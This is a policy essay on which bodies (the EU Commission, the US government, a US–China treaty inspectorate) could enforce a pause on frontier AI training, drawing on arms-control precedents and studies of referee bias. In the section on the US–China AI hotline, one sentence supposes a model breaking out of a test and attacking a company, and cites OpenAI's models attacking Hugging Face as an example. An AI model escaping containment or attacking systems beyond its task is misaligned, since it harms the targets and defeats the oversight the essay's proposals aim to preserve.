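The European Union has more applicable law. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

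The Commission can demand documents, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from sale. It can fine companies that break the rules or refuse access up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers reach training only indirectly. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and they may learn this before training ends. The Act's accompanying code of practice also calls for risk assessments during development. But the Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and it gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run. A lab could keep its best model out of Europe and use it in-house to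 build the next one.

| | Can it demand evidence? | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop training? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | No | No | None |
| FTC | Yes, for a consumer protection case | Only through a case about unfair or deceptive conduct | Not directly | Usually none for a first offence |
| California, under SB 53 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No | No | $1 million per violation |
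| European Commission | Yes | Yes, within the EU | No | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |

Even the European fine might not deter a leading lab. Suppose a lab earns $100 billion a year, so the maximum fine is $3 billion. If cheating makes the lab 50 percentage points more likely to be found guilty, it adds at most $1.5 billion to the expected fine, and the fine won't deter a lab that expects to gain more than that. Losing European customers would probably hurt more, but a lab might accept that for a few months if it expected to return with a much better model.

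### Amodei's five principles

The law that Amodei outlined in November would go further than any of these. It would cover only companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. It has five parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** A lab would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
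2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or the auditors they license would have to test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, or its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to admit outside evaluators with access roughly like an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A lab would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
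5. **Pacing the frontier.** At set levels of ability, the government would block training or deployment of models whose safety and security hadn't improved to match.

Amodei rejects a pause in the same essay, yet the second and fifth principles would give the government the legal power to order one. They go beyond Anthropic's June proposal, which would have let the government block a model's release but not its training. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

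Lifland (2026), responding for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the first three principles and thinks the government should be able to block training. Lifland writes that officials would inevitably make disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is still poor, but that this would be better than trusting labs to weigh the risks of their own work.

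### How much time would a waiting period buy?

The waiting period would be the easiest of these ideas to turn into a rule. It starts when a lab finishes training a model and ends after a fixed number of days, so nobody has to decide when the lab is safe enough to continue. But the lab can keep working with its previous model while it waits.

Suppose a lab's previous model makes its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and its new model would make it 2.4 times as fast. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found roughly the first speedup at Anthropic. During a 60-day wait to use the new model, the lab does 120 days' worth of unaided research instead of 144. The new model can then make up the missing 24 days' worth in 10 days, so the wait delays the lab by only 10 days. If the new model instead made research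 four times as fast, the wait would delay the lab by 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows a lab most when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when a slowdown is most useful.

More detailed models give similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, apply the rule repeatedly in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and find that it delays superintelligence by about four months. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they aren't independent, but they suggest that the waiting period alone would delay AI by much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing could provide.

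Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate that a wait of this length would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer.

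Anthropic also postponed its next model's main training stage from November until at least January. In September, TechRadar complained in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that no lab calling for restraint had named a model it would delay. Anthropic has now come close to naming one. However, its other research continues, and Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

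A referee would face difficult judgments even under the waiting rule. A lab could release a series of small upgrades and argue that none was "significantly" more capable than the last, or it could delay declaring a model finished. Anthropic's own version lets staff use the new model immediately for safety and security work, so an auditor would have to separate that work from research that makes models more capable. Amodei's proposal would also let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. That would make the rule more useful if AI progress sped up, but a lab would have to trust whoever ran the agency.

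### What the critics and the White House object to

Mowshowitz mainly objects to the assumption behind the principles. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that Amodei has to believe that competent work and moderate caution can make AI's risks acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks this is partly true of today's systems, for which safeguards solve most of the problems. But he considers even the best safety practices at Anthropic "woefully inadequate" for future systems. If he is right, a government could enforce the principles perfectly and still let labs build something they can't control.

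He strongly agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, and that compliance shouldn't protect labs from lawsuits. The first point addresses one of Mowshowitz's main complaints about Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have overridden a great deal of state law.

Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if that work isn't done soon.

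The White House had rejected this kind of law before Amodei proposed it. When Trump signed the Accord, he said that AI companies should police themselves. At the same event, Vice President JD Vance promoted working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already given the main strategic objection, that China wouldn't pause. Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. The two sides therefore disagree about how much time the United States can spare, as well as about regulation.

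### Why might labs doubt a government referee?

Anthropic has the most reason to worry, because it spent much of 2026 in dispute with the government. The Defense Department had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

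Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply. He then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

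The officials in that dispute wanted fewer restrictions on AI, and they threatened to use the same law that Biden had used to monitor training. Anthropic could reasonably fear that an official who had the power to stop its training would use that power to win an unrelated argument. In the earlier example, an honest lab started to cheat when its risk of a wrongful finding rose from 0.1 to 0.4. A lab that expects hostile officials may estimate its own risk to be that high.

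Some of the people involved now sit on the task force. One vice chair, Emil Michael, is a senior defence official who publicly called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" during the dispute. Another, Scott Kupor, is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI. A third, Andrew Ferguson, leads the FTC, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI.

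Labs and their leaders also spend money on politics. Campaign finance records show that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a fund that supports Trump, and Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect him in 2024. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. This spending doesn't show that an official would favour OpenAI or disfavour Anthropic in a ruling, and the FTC is investigating both companies. But each lab could point to a rival with allies in government, and in the two-lab game a lab's suspicion that its rival is treated leniently is enough to break an agreement.

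A new administration could change which lab the government favors. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule with a signature, and in March 2025 he dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC. A pause based on a president's order could end just as suddenly, leaving the lab that had complied most faithfully furthest behind. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, though officials could still enforce it weakly.

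The government also wants to win the AI race. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. This could make the government lenient toward whichever American lab was ahead, or lead it to exempt military work. Europe's AI Act already excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an American pause had a similar exemption, a lab with a military contract might keep training while its competitors waited, and could later use the methods it developed in its commercial models.

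The European Commission has less of a stake in whether OpenAI beats Anthropic, so in that respect it might be a fairer referee. But it would have little power to stop training in American data centres, and an American lab might suspect it of favouring European developers such as Mistral.

### Why only a state can compel

The other candidates' more basic weakness is that a lab can refuse them. Anthropic can end METR's access, and a lab can leave a voluntary agreement when staying becomes expensive. A government with the right law could bind every lab in its territory, including labs that never wanted to slow down and labs founded after the pause began. It could search a data centre, order a company to stop, and prosecute executives who hid a training run. Labs obeying such an order would also avoid most of the antitrust problem.

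Labs may therefore have to choose between a government referee they distrust and a nongovernmental one they can ignore. A referee they can ignore would be enough only if every lab preferred a joint pause to leading alone. Otherwise someone has to penalize labs that break the pause, and nobody outside government can reliably do that.

A legislature can make a biased referee less dangerous by leaving it less to decide. AI Futures Project proposes four rules for slowing American labs, which differ a good deal in this respect:

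| Rule | What the auditor has to establish | Room for favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| All of a lab's compute serves outside customers | Whether any chips are doing other work | Little |
| At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to safety research that the lab publishes | How the lab divides its compute, and what it has published | Little, apart from exceptions to publication |
| AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which tasks count as AI research, and which model did them | Some |
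| A lab's risk of causing an existential catastrophe stays below a limit, perhaps 1% a month | How dangerous the lab's work is | A great deal |

The first rule would be a pause. The second would avoid the argument over whether alignment research counts as development. A lab could still use its safety allowance to make its models more capable, but it would have to publish the results, so its competitors would benefit too. The group would keep the allowance small at first, since some published work would still speed up the field.

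Numerical rules also favor some labs over others. The first half of the second rule would barely affect a lab whose customers already use 70% of its chips, while a lab with few customers would have to find more or leave chips idle. But once the rule is in place, everyone can argue about the same number. If a lab used only 50% of its compute to serve customers, that would be a clear breach, and auditors or whistleblowers could expose it if an official ignored it.

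AI Futures Project thinks the fourth rule would be the best of the four if assessors applied it well, because it would slow labs only when slowing down made them safer, but also the easiest to abuse. Suppose three assessors put a lab's monthly risk at 0.7%, 0.9% and 1.3%. If the government weights them equally, the average is 0.97% and the lab can continue. If it counts the most pessimistic assessor twice, the average is 1.05% and the lab must stop. The government could defend either weighting, and the lab would find it very hard to prove bias.

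Amodei's fifth principle is closest to this last rule, because someone would have to judge whether a model's safety had kept up with its abilities. Anthropic, his company, might be safer under a cruder limit on compute, given how the government treated it in 2026.

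## Could an international body referee between the United States and China?

Even the strictest law in either country would leave the other's labs, such as China's DeepSeek, free to carry on. To enforce a pause in both, the two governments would have to inspect each other or set up a body to do it for them. In September 2026 they agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, but a hotline can't be used for inspections. The most detailed plan for an inspection body is a full treaty drafted by a group of researchers.

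### A treaty with two countries in charge

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that governments stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans at every mental task until somebody knows how to do it safely. They think learning how could take decades, so their draft is closer to a prohibition than a pause. Most of its mechanisms would also suit a shorter stop.

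The draft limits the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No restriction |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Developers need approval first, and inspectors may monitor the run |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 of further training on an older model | Banned |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 calculations, so the ban would prohibit anyone from training it again. Companies could keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because better methods keep producing more capable models from the same number of calculations, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

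Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a declared site under inspection. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern and fund the agreement. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections, and order a pause in a training run if the model showed worrying abilities. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

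The two governments would do much of the inspecting. Before any run between the limits, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve it in writing. Both governments would place auditors in organisations whose permitted work was close to banned research. They would also continue their own intelligence work, and the technical body would pass them everything it learned.

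A referee staffed by officials from both countries would be unusual, but it could reassure competing labs within one country. For example, OpenAI might suspect American officials of favouring Anthropic. A Chinese inspector who also had to sign off would have no obvious reason to share that preference. However, that inspector would also see both labs' training code, which each lab might consider worse than having a biased American official.

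### The accused would have a veto

Scher and colleagues set out a ladder of responses to a suspected violation:

1. The worried country notifies the other, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation fails to satisfy, the worried country can ask the council to step in and can request a challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected site. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's call.
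3. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, a country can sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It has to explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop.

The first two steps might take only a week or two, which is fast enough to detect most secret programmes before they catch up. Consent is the bigger problem, because the council decides by consensus and the draft doesn't exclude a member under suspicion. Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Inspectors would already be working at the declared sites, so the veto would protect the undeclared ones, where a government would put a secret project.

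The proposed challenge inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its 41-member council votes against it. Even so, no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Countries may hesitate to make an accusation that could be embarrassing or invite one in return.

With the council deadlocked, the United States and China would each have to punish the other alone. The draft says that countries should not treat a measured strike as an act of aggression, and that the council would review it afterwards. It's hard to imagine China accepting an American missile strike on a data centre outside Shanghai as enforcement of the treaty. The two could act together against a third country and would probably succeed. The draft is therefore weakest against the two countries that have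 nearly all the frontier labs.

### How would a country leave?

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would require less. AI Frontiers proposes whole-lab inspectors who could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or permit only training that improves safety without adding much ability. If a country refused or expelled inspectors, the article predicts that the other would slow it down anyway by cutting off chip supplies or sabotaging its training runs. So this plan also relies on one rival retaliating against the other.

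Finke focuses on how an agreement should end, which earlier proposals mostly neglected. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies what would make its restrictions unnecessary. Several let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

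| | Scher and colleagues | AI Frontiers | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The two governments and a joint technical body | Inspectors from each country in the other's labs | Left open |
| Main penalty for a great power | Retaliation by the other, up to military force | Chip controls or sabotage by the other | Damage to its reputation |
| How long it lasts | Until superintelligence is safe to build | Not specified | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
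| How a country leaves | 12 months' notice, after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters | Not specified | Four months' notice |

Finke would use the five years to set up an organisation that proposes conditions for raising the training limit. The governments would have to accept those conditions, extend the agreement or let it end. This way, they would not have to agree at the start on what safe AI would look like. But Finke admits that developers who expect a fixed end date can spend the last months preparing to race.

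The four months' notice is for an emergency in which a country outside the agreement starts to build a data centre large enough to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Scher and colleagues' longer notice would give everyone else more warning, but their condition about chips seems unrealistic. A government that is leaving because it fears for its survival won't disarm first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties didn't stop North Korea.

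If countries shared control of their AI chips, leaving a pause agreement could become pointless. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's. A milder version would use offline licensing, with several countries renewing each chip's licence. Finke assumes that governments won't have such a system, which is the safer assumption for now because the hardware isn't secure enough.

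If the scheme worked, a country that broke or left the agreement would lose the use of its chips within weeks, and its rival wouldn't need to bomb anything. But each country could also threaten to shut down the other's AI industry in any unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. Suppose Beijing thought there was a 5% chance each year that Washington would misuse its key. The chance of misuse at some point in a five-year agreement would then be about 23%, a large risk for a country whose hospitals and banks run on those chips.

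Spreading the keys more widely would reduce the risk. Suppose the United States, China and three smaller countries each held a key, and chips stopped only if three of the five withheld permission. Neither power could then shut down the other's chips alone or veto a shutdown of its own. China would have to persuade two of the three smaller keyholders that the United States had cheated. It is unclear whether either power would let three smaller countries decide that.

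### What Beijing and Washington hold against each other

China's first official response to Amodei's September essay was cold. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo neither accepted nor explicitly refused a joint slowdown, and called for AI development to be open and inclusive.

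Beijing's offence is understandable. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the same essay warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the world and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. To a Chinese official, this could look like a proposal that China slow down while staying behind.

Other Chinese statements are more encouraging. At the Washington summit in late September, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Some Chinese scientists went much further in March 2024, when a group that included Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, met Western colleagues in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit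 human approval. This is close to what Amodei now wants to regulate. But neither Yao's group nor the 1,200 lab employees who signed the July statement make government policy.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a global body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal focused mainly on sharing AI with poorer countries and coordinating rules, and it gave the organisation no inspectors. Washington would be unlikely to accept a referee based in Shanghai anyway. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

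The United States complains that Chinese labs copy American models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American labs forbid competitors to distill their models, but the technique is common and legal in itself. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice, according to Reuters. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason China had narrowed the gap with the United States, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

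A pause would worsen the quarrel over distillation, which means training one model on another's output. American labs would stop training new models, but their finished models would still be answering questions, and Chinese labs could keep training on the answers. The draft treaty might not prevent this. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of another model's output would therefore take about 1.8 × 10^21 calculations, less than a fifth of the level at which inspectors would get involved. If Washington asked the referee to police distillation too, Beijing could reasonably object that the referee was protecting American companies' sales.

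Export controls would be just as awkward. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but sales of chipmaking machines would need approval from both governments. China could therefore buy the chips that Washington now withholds, though only for permitted uses. That access might be China's best reason to join, but it would also give American opponents their best argument against the treaty. Without a treaty, the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would be harder for a foreign inspector to track than one Taiwanese manufacturer.

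The hotline is at least a start. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". A day later, China's State Council confirmed both but called them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The next round of talks was due by November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

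None of this limits what either country may build, and the summit produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*. The channel would be most useful if an American model broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Beijing had to decide whether somebody had ordered the attack. Economic officials had discussed early warnings of such threats before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. In the staged plan that Scher and colleagues attach to their draft, governments would later announce large training runs in advance and exchange confidential reports on their data centres, which an inspectorate could then check.

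### Inspectors who worked with spies

The draft cites the UN Special Commission in Iraq (UNSCOM) as a precedent for using force when a country defies inspectors. UNSCOM's history also gives reason to question who the inspectors work for.

The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and often kept paying them. Because Iraq was hiding things, UNSCOM also needed intelligence, and the United States provided much of it, including flights by U-2 spy planes. The inspectors destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons, and in 1995 their questions about imported bacterial growth medium helped force Iraq to admit to having run a biological weapons programme.

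From the mid-1990s UNSCOM also listened to the radio traffic of the Iraqi security services to learn how they were concealing weapons. The same services guarded Saddam Hussein, whom Washington wanted to remove. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover for its own eavesdropping, partly through equipment hidden in UNSCOM's monitoring system without UNSCOM's knowledge. The reports gave Iraq evidence for its years-old accusation that the inspectors were spies.

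By then the inspections had ended. In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq wasn't cooperating, UNSCOM's staff left, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees on UN salaries. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but wouldn't give them information in return.

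The technical body that Scher and colleagues propose would give everything it learned to American and Chinese intelligence, which Blix refused to do. It would do so openly, and both powers would get the same information, whereas Iraq could never inspect an American base. This symmetry makes the arrangement more tolerable for China and the United States, but not for France, which would have American and Chinese inspectors in its labs and no seat on the council.

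The Iraqi case also shows why a government might hesitate to declare its data centres. Members would have to submit a register of data centre locations within 120 days, and according to the draft treaty's commentary, one reason to concentrate chips is that it makes them easier to disable. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so the register would reveal more about smaller ones. But the treaty also authorises strikes on the sites in the register, which could make Chinese military leaders reluctant to approve it.

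### Rivals who inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil solved a similar problem without relying solely on a neutral outsider. In the 1970s and 1980s, each had a secret uranium enrichment programme and suspected the other of wanting a bomb. Neither would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought unfair because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons.

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil founded a joint agency, ABACC, to account for all their nuclear material. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites, and Argentines and Brazilians take turns in the agency's top post. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites around the world, joined the arrangement through a four-way agreement later that year. It works alongside ABACC but reaches its own conclusions.

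Each kind of inspector makes up for a weakness in the other. Argentina doesn't have to rely on the IAEA's word about Brazil, because its own citizens have been inside the plants. The IAEA's inspections also reassure other countries, which might otherwise suspect the two neighbours of covering for each other. A similar arrangement for AI could pair American and Chinese inspectors with a third team that neither government employed. OpenAI and Anthropic might also find such a team useful, since the two governments could otherwise overlook a breach that suited them both.

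ABACC's members also found a way to protect trade secrets. When Brazil opened an enrichment plant at Resende, it wouldn't let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges, which it said were better than other countries'. After a dispute in 2004, they agreed that screens would hide the machines but inspectors could examine the pipes and measure the uranium going in and out. AI inspectors could similarly count chips and measure power and network traffic without reading a lab's code, though they would learn less from that than nuclear inspectors do from measuring uranium.

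Still, Argentina and Brazil had an easier task. They had already replaced their military governments with civilian ones, and their presidents had toured each other's once-secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. Neither country had a bomb or was close to one, and much of the mistrust had gone by the time ABACC opened. The United States and China would start with a hotline, in the middle of a race that both want to win.

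### Can inspectors treat chips like uranium?

Nuclear inspectors record how much uranium or plutonium enters and leaves a plant, and investigate if the figures don't match. For plutonium, they aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb.

This kind of accounting works for chips, which inspectors can count and seal, but not for models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A country could also hand over a forbidden model and keep a copy, which it couldn't do with stolen plutonium. An AI inspectorate therefore has to detect a training run before it finishes, because it can't reliably undo one afterwards.

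The comparison also fails because data centres can switch to forbidden uses more quickly. A uranium enrichment plant needs time to go from supplying reactors to supplying bombs, but a data centre can stop answering customers and start training a model the same afternoon. Military sites are an added difficulty, since no government wants foreign inspectors in its armed forces' data centres. The draft treaty allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, though its drafters admit that other members may think this unfair.

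Most frontier developers are private companies, but they could still be inspected. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private factories, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American ones comply. But a treaty binds governments, and a government might quietly welcome a breach by its own leading lab. If the penalty fell on the whole country, a lab that had kept every rule could also lose its chips because a domestic competitor had cheated. A treaty would need to separate penalties for companies from penalties for states, which Scher and colleagues' ladder barely does.

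AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Each side had thousands of warheads, so hiding a few wouldn't have changed the balance, but a single hidden training run might if it produced a system that could speed up the next one. The warhead inspections show that enemies can let each other into their most secret sites when both gain from it, but they are weaker evidence that inspectors could catch every violation that matters.

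### What could smaller countries do?

In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the security researcher Muhammad Amir argues that nuclear arms control offers suitable methods for AI but not a suitable means of enforcement, because data, algorithms, computing power and talent are spread across the world economy. He cites Huawei, which within a year of tighter American chip controls was selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip that the controls were meant to prevent.

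Amir thinks middle powers such as Australia can't enforce a pause, but can bring the rivals together and draft rules that neither would accept from the other. He would start with rules that a country gains from keeping even if its rival breaks them. One would require a human to authorise any use of lethal force, because an army whose machines can escalate on their own endangers itself first. Another would set up crisis communications.

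This is sensible, but a country that joined a pause on training, however well drafted, would need proof that its rival had stopped too. Amir accepts this, so he gives up on a pause. His rules might build some trust for a later agreement but would not slow any lab in the meantime.

He may also underrate what some middle powers control. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. If the Netherlands and South Korea withheld these, they could limit how fast any country added computing power. This would work slowly, since it couldn't stop a training run on chips that a lab already had. The two countries would also find it hard to defy Washington, which has pressed the Netherlands for years to restrict sales to China.

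Middle powers have their own reasons to want a say. Amir writes that when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Customers in other countries lost access because of a decision their governments had no part in. A treaty run by Washington and Beijing could cut off access in the same way on a larger scale.

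Smaller countries could probably help most by providing people and places. They could supply the third team of inspectors or hold some of the keys. They could also host chips. Scher and colleagues suggest moving important data centres to third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. All of this would require the consent of the two great powers, but smaller countries could draft an agreement without it. Drafting takes time. Ireland began to press the United Nations for a ban on spreading nuclear weapons in 1958, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature ten years later. If Washington and Beijing ever decide they want a pause, they will want a text within weeks, so somebody would need to have written and argued over it already.

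## What makes contestants accept a referee they doubt?

Every candidate so far, from METR to a joint American and Chinese inspectorate, has given some lab or government a reason to doubt it. Some of those doubts are probably justified. But contestants also doubt referees who have done nothing wrong, so it's unclear how much we can infer from their complaints.

### Two crowds at one football game

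On November 23, 1951, the American football teams of Dartmouth and Princeton played a rough game. Princeton's star left with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player with a broken leg. The officials penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25. A week later, the psychologists Hastorf and Cantril asked students at both colleges which team had started the rough play (*They Saw a Game*, 1954). Of the Princeton students, 86% blamed Dartmouth. Only 36% of the Dartmouth students did, and most of the others blamed both teams.

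Hastorf and Cantril then showed the same film of the game to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students, who noted every rule violation they saw.

| | Average breaches seen by Dartmouth's team | Average breaches seen by Princeton's team |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The two groups nearly agreed on how many fouls Princeton's players committed, but Princeton students saw more than twice as many fouls by Dartmouth's players as Dartmouth students did. One Dartmouth alumnus who watched the film couldn't find the fouls he had heard about. He assumed somebody had cut them out, and sent a telegram asking for the missing part.

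In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) studied how partisans judge a supposedly neutral party. They showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. The average rating was 2.9 among the 68 pro-Israeli students and 6.7 among the 27 pro-Arab students.

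Part of the disagreement was about what the programmes contained. Pro-Arab students thought that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. But the two groups still disagreed about fairness after the researchers allowed for that difference. Ross later explained to the Washington Post that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will call somebody biased for saying it is grey.

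The students who rated themselves best informed saw the most bias, which suggests that experts at rival labs may not be easier to satisfy than the public. Strong feelings also seem to matter. In earlier studies with people who cared little about the 1980 presidential election, the researchers found no general tendency to see hostile coverage. Labs have billions of dollars at stake, so they are unlikely to be as indifferent as those people were.

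Accusations from both sides don't prove that a referee is fair. Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of fair coverage, so they didn't infer from such accusations that the news programmes were fair. Suppose labs A and B would each complain about a fair referee 80% of the time. If the referee favoured A, then A would complain half the time, to keep up the pressure, and B 95% of the time. Both would complain about the fair referee in 64% of cases and about the biased one in 47.5%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely and then heard both labs complain should put the chance of a fair referee at only 57%. Both labs would also complain about a careless referee.

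### Referees who really were biased

Football referees decide how much time to add at the end of a match. The economists Luis Garicano, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Canice Prendergast found in 2005 that Spanish referees used this discretion to help the home team. In close matches they added about four minutes when the home side was a goal behind, and about two when it was a goal ahead. Dohmen, in *The Influence of Social Forces*, found a similar bias in 3,519 German matches, which was stronger in stadiums where no running track separated the crowd from the pitch.

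The usual explanation for referees' favoritism is that they give in to the crowd without meaning to. Békés, Borza and Fleck argue in *Favoritism Under Multiple Sources of Social Pressure* that the crowd isn't the only source of pressure. Such pressure should worry a lab when evaluators are embedded at its rival, because the rival's staff are the equivalent of a home crowd.

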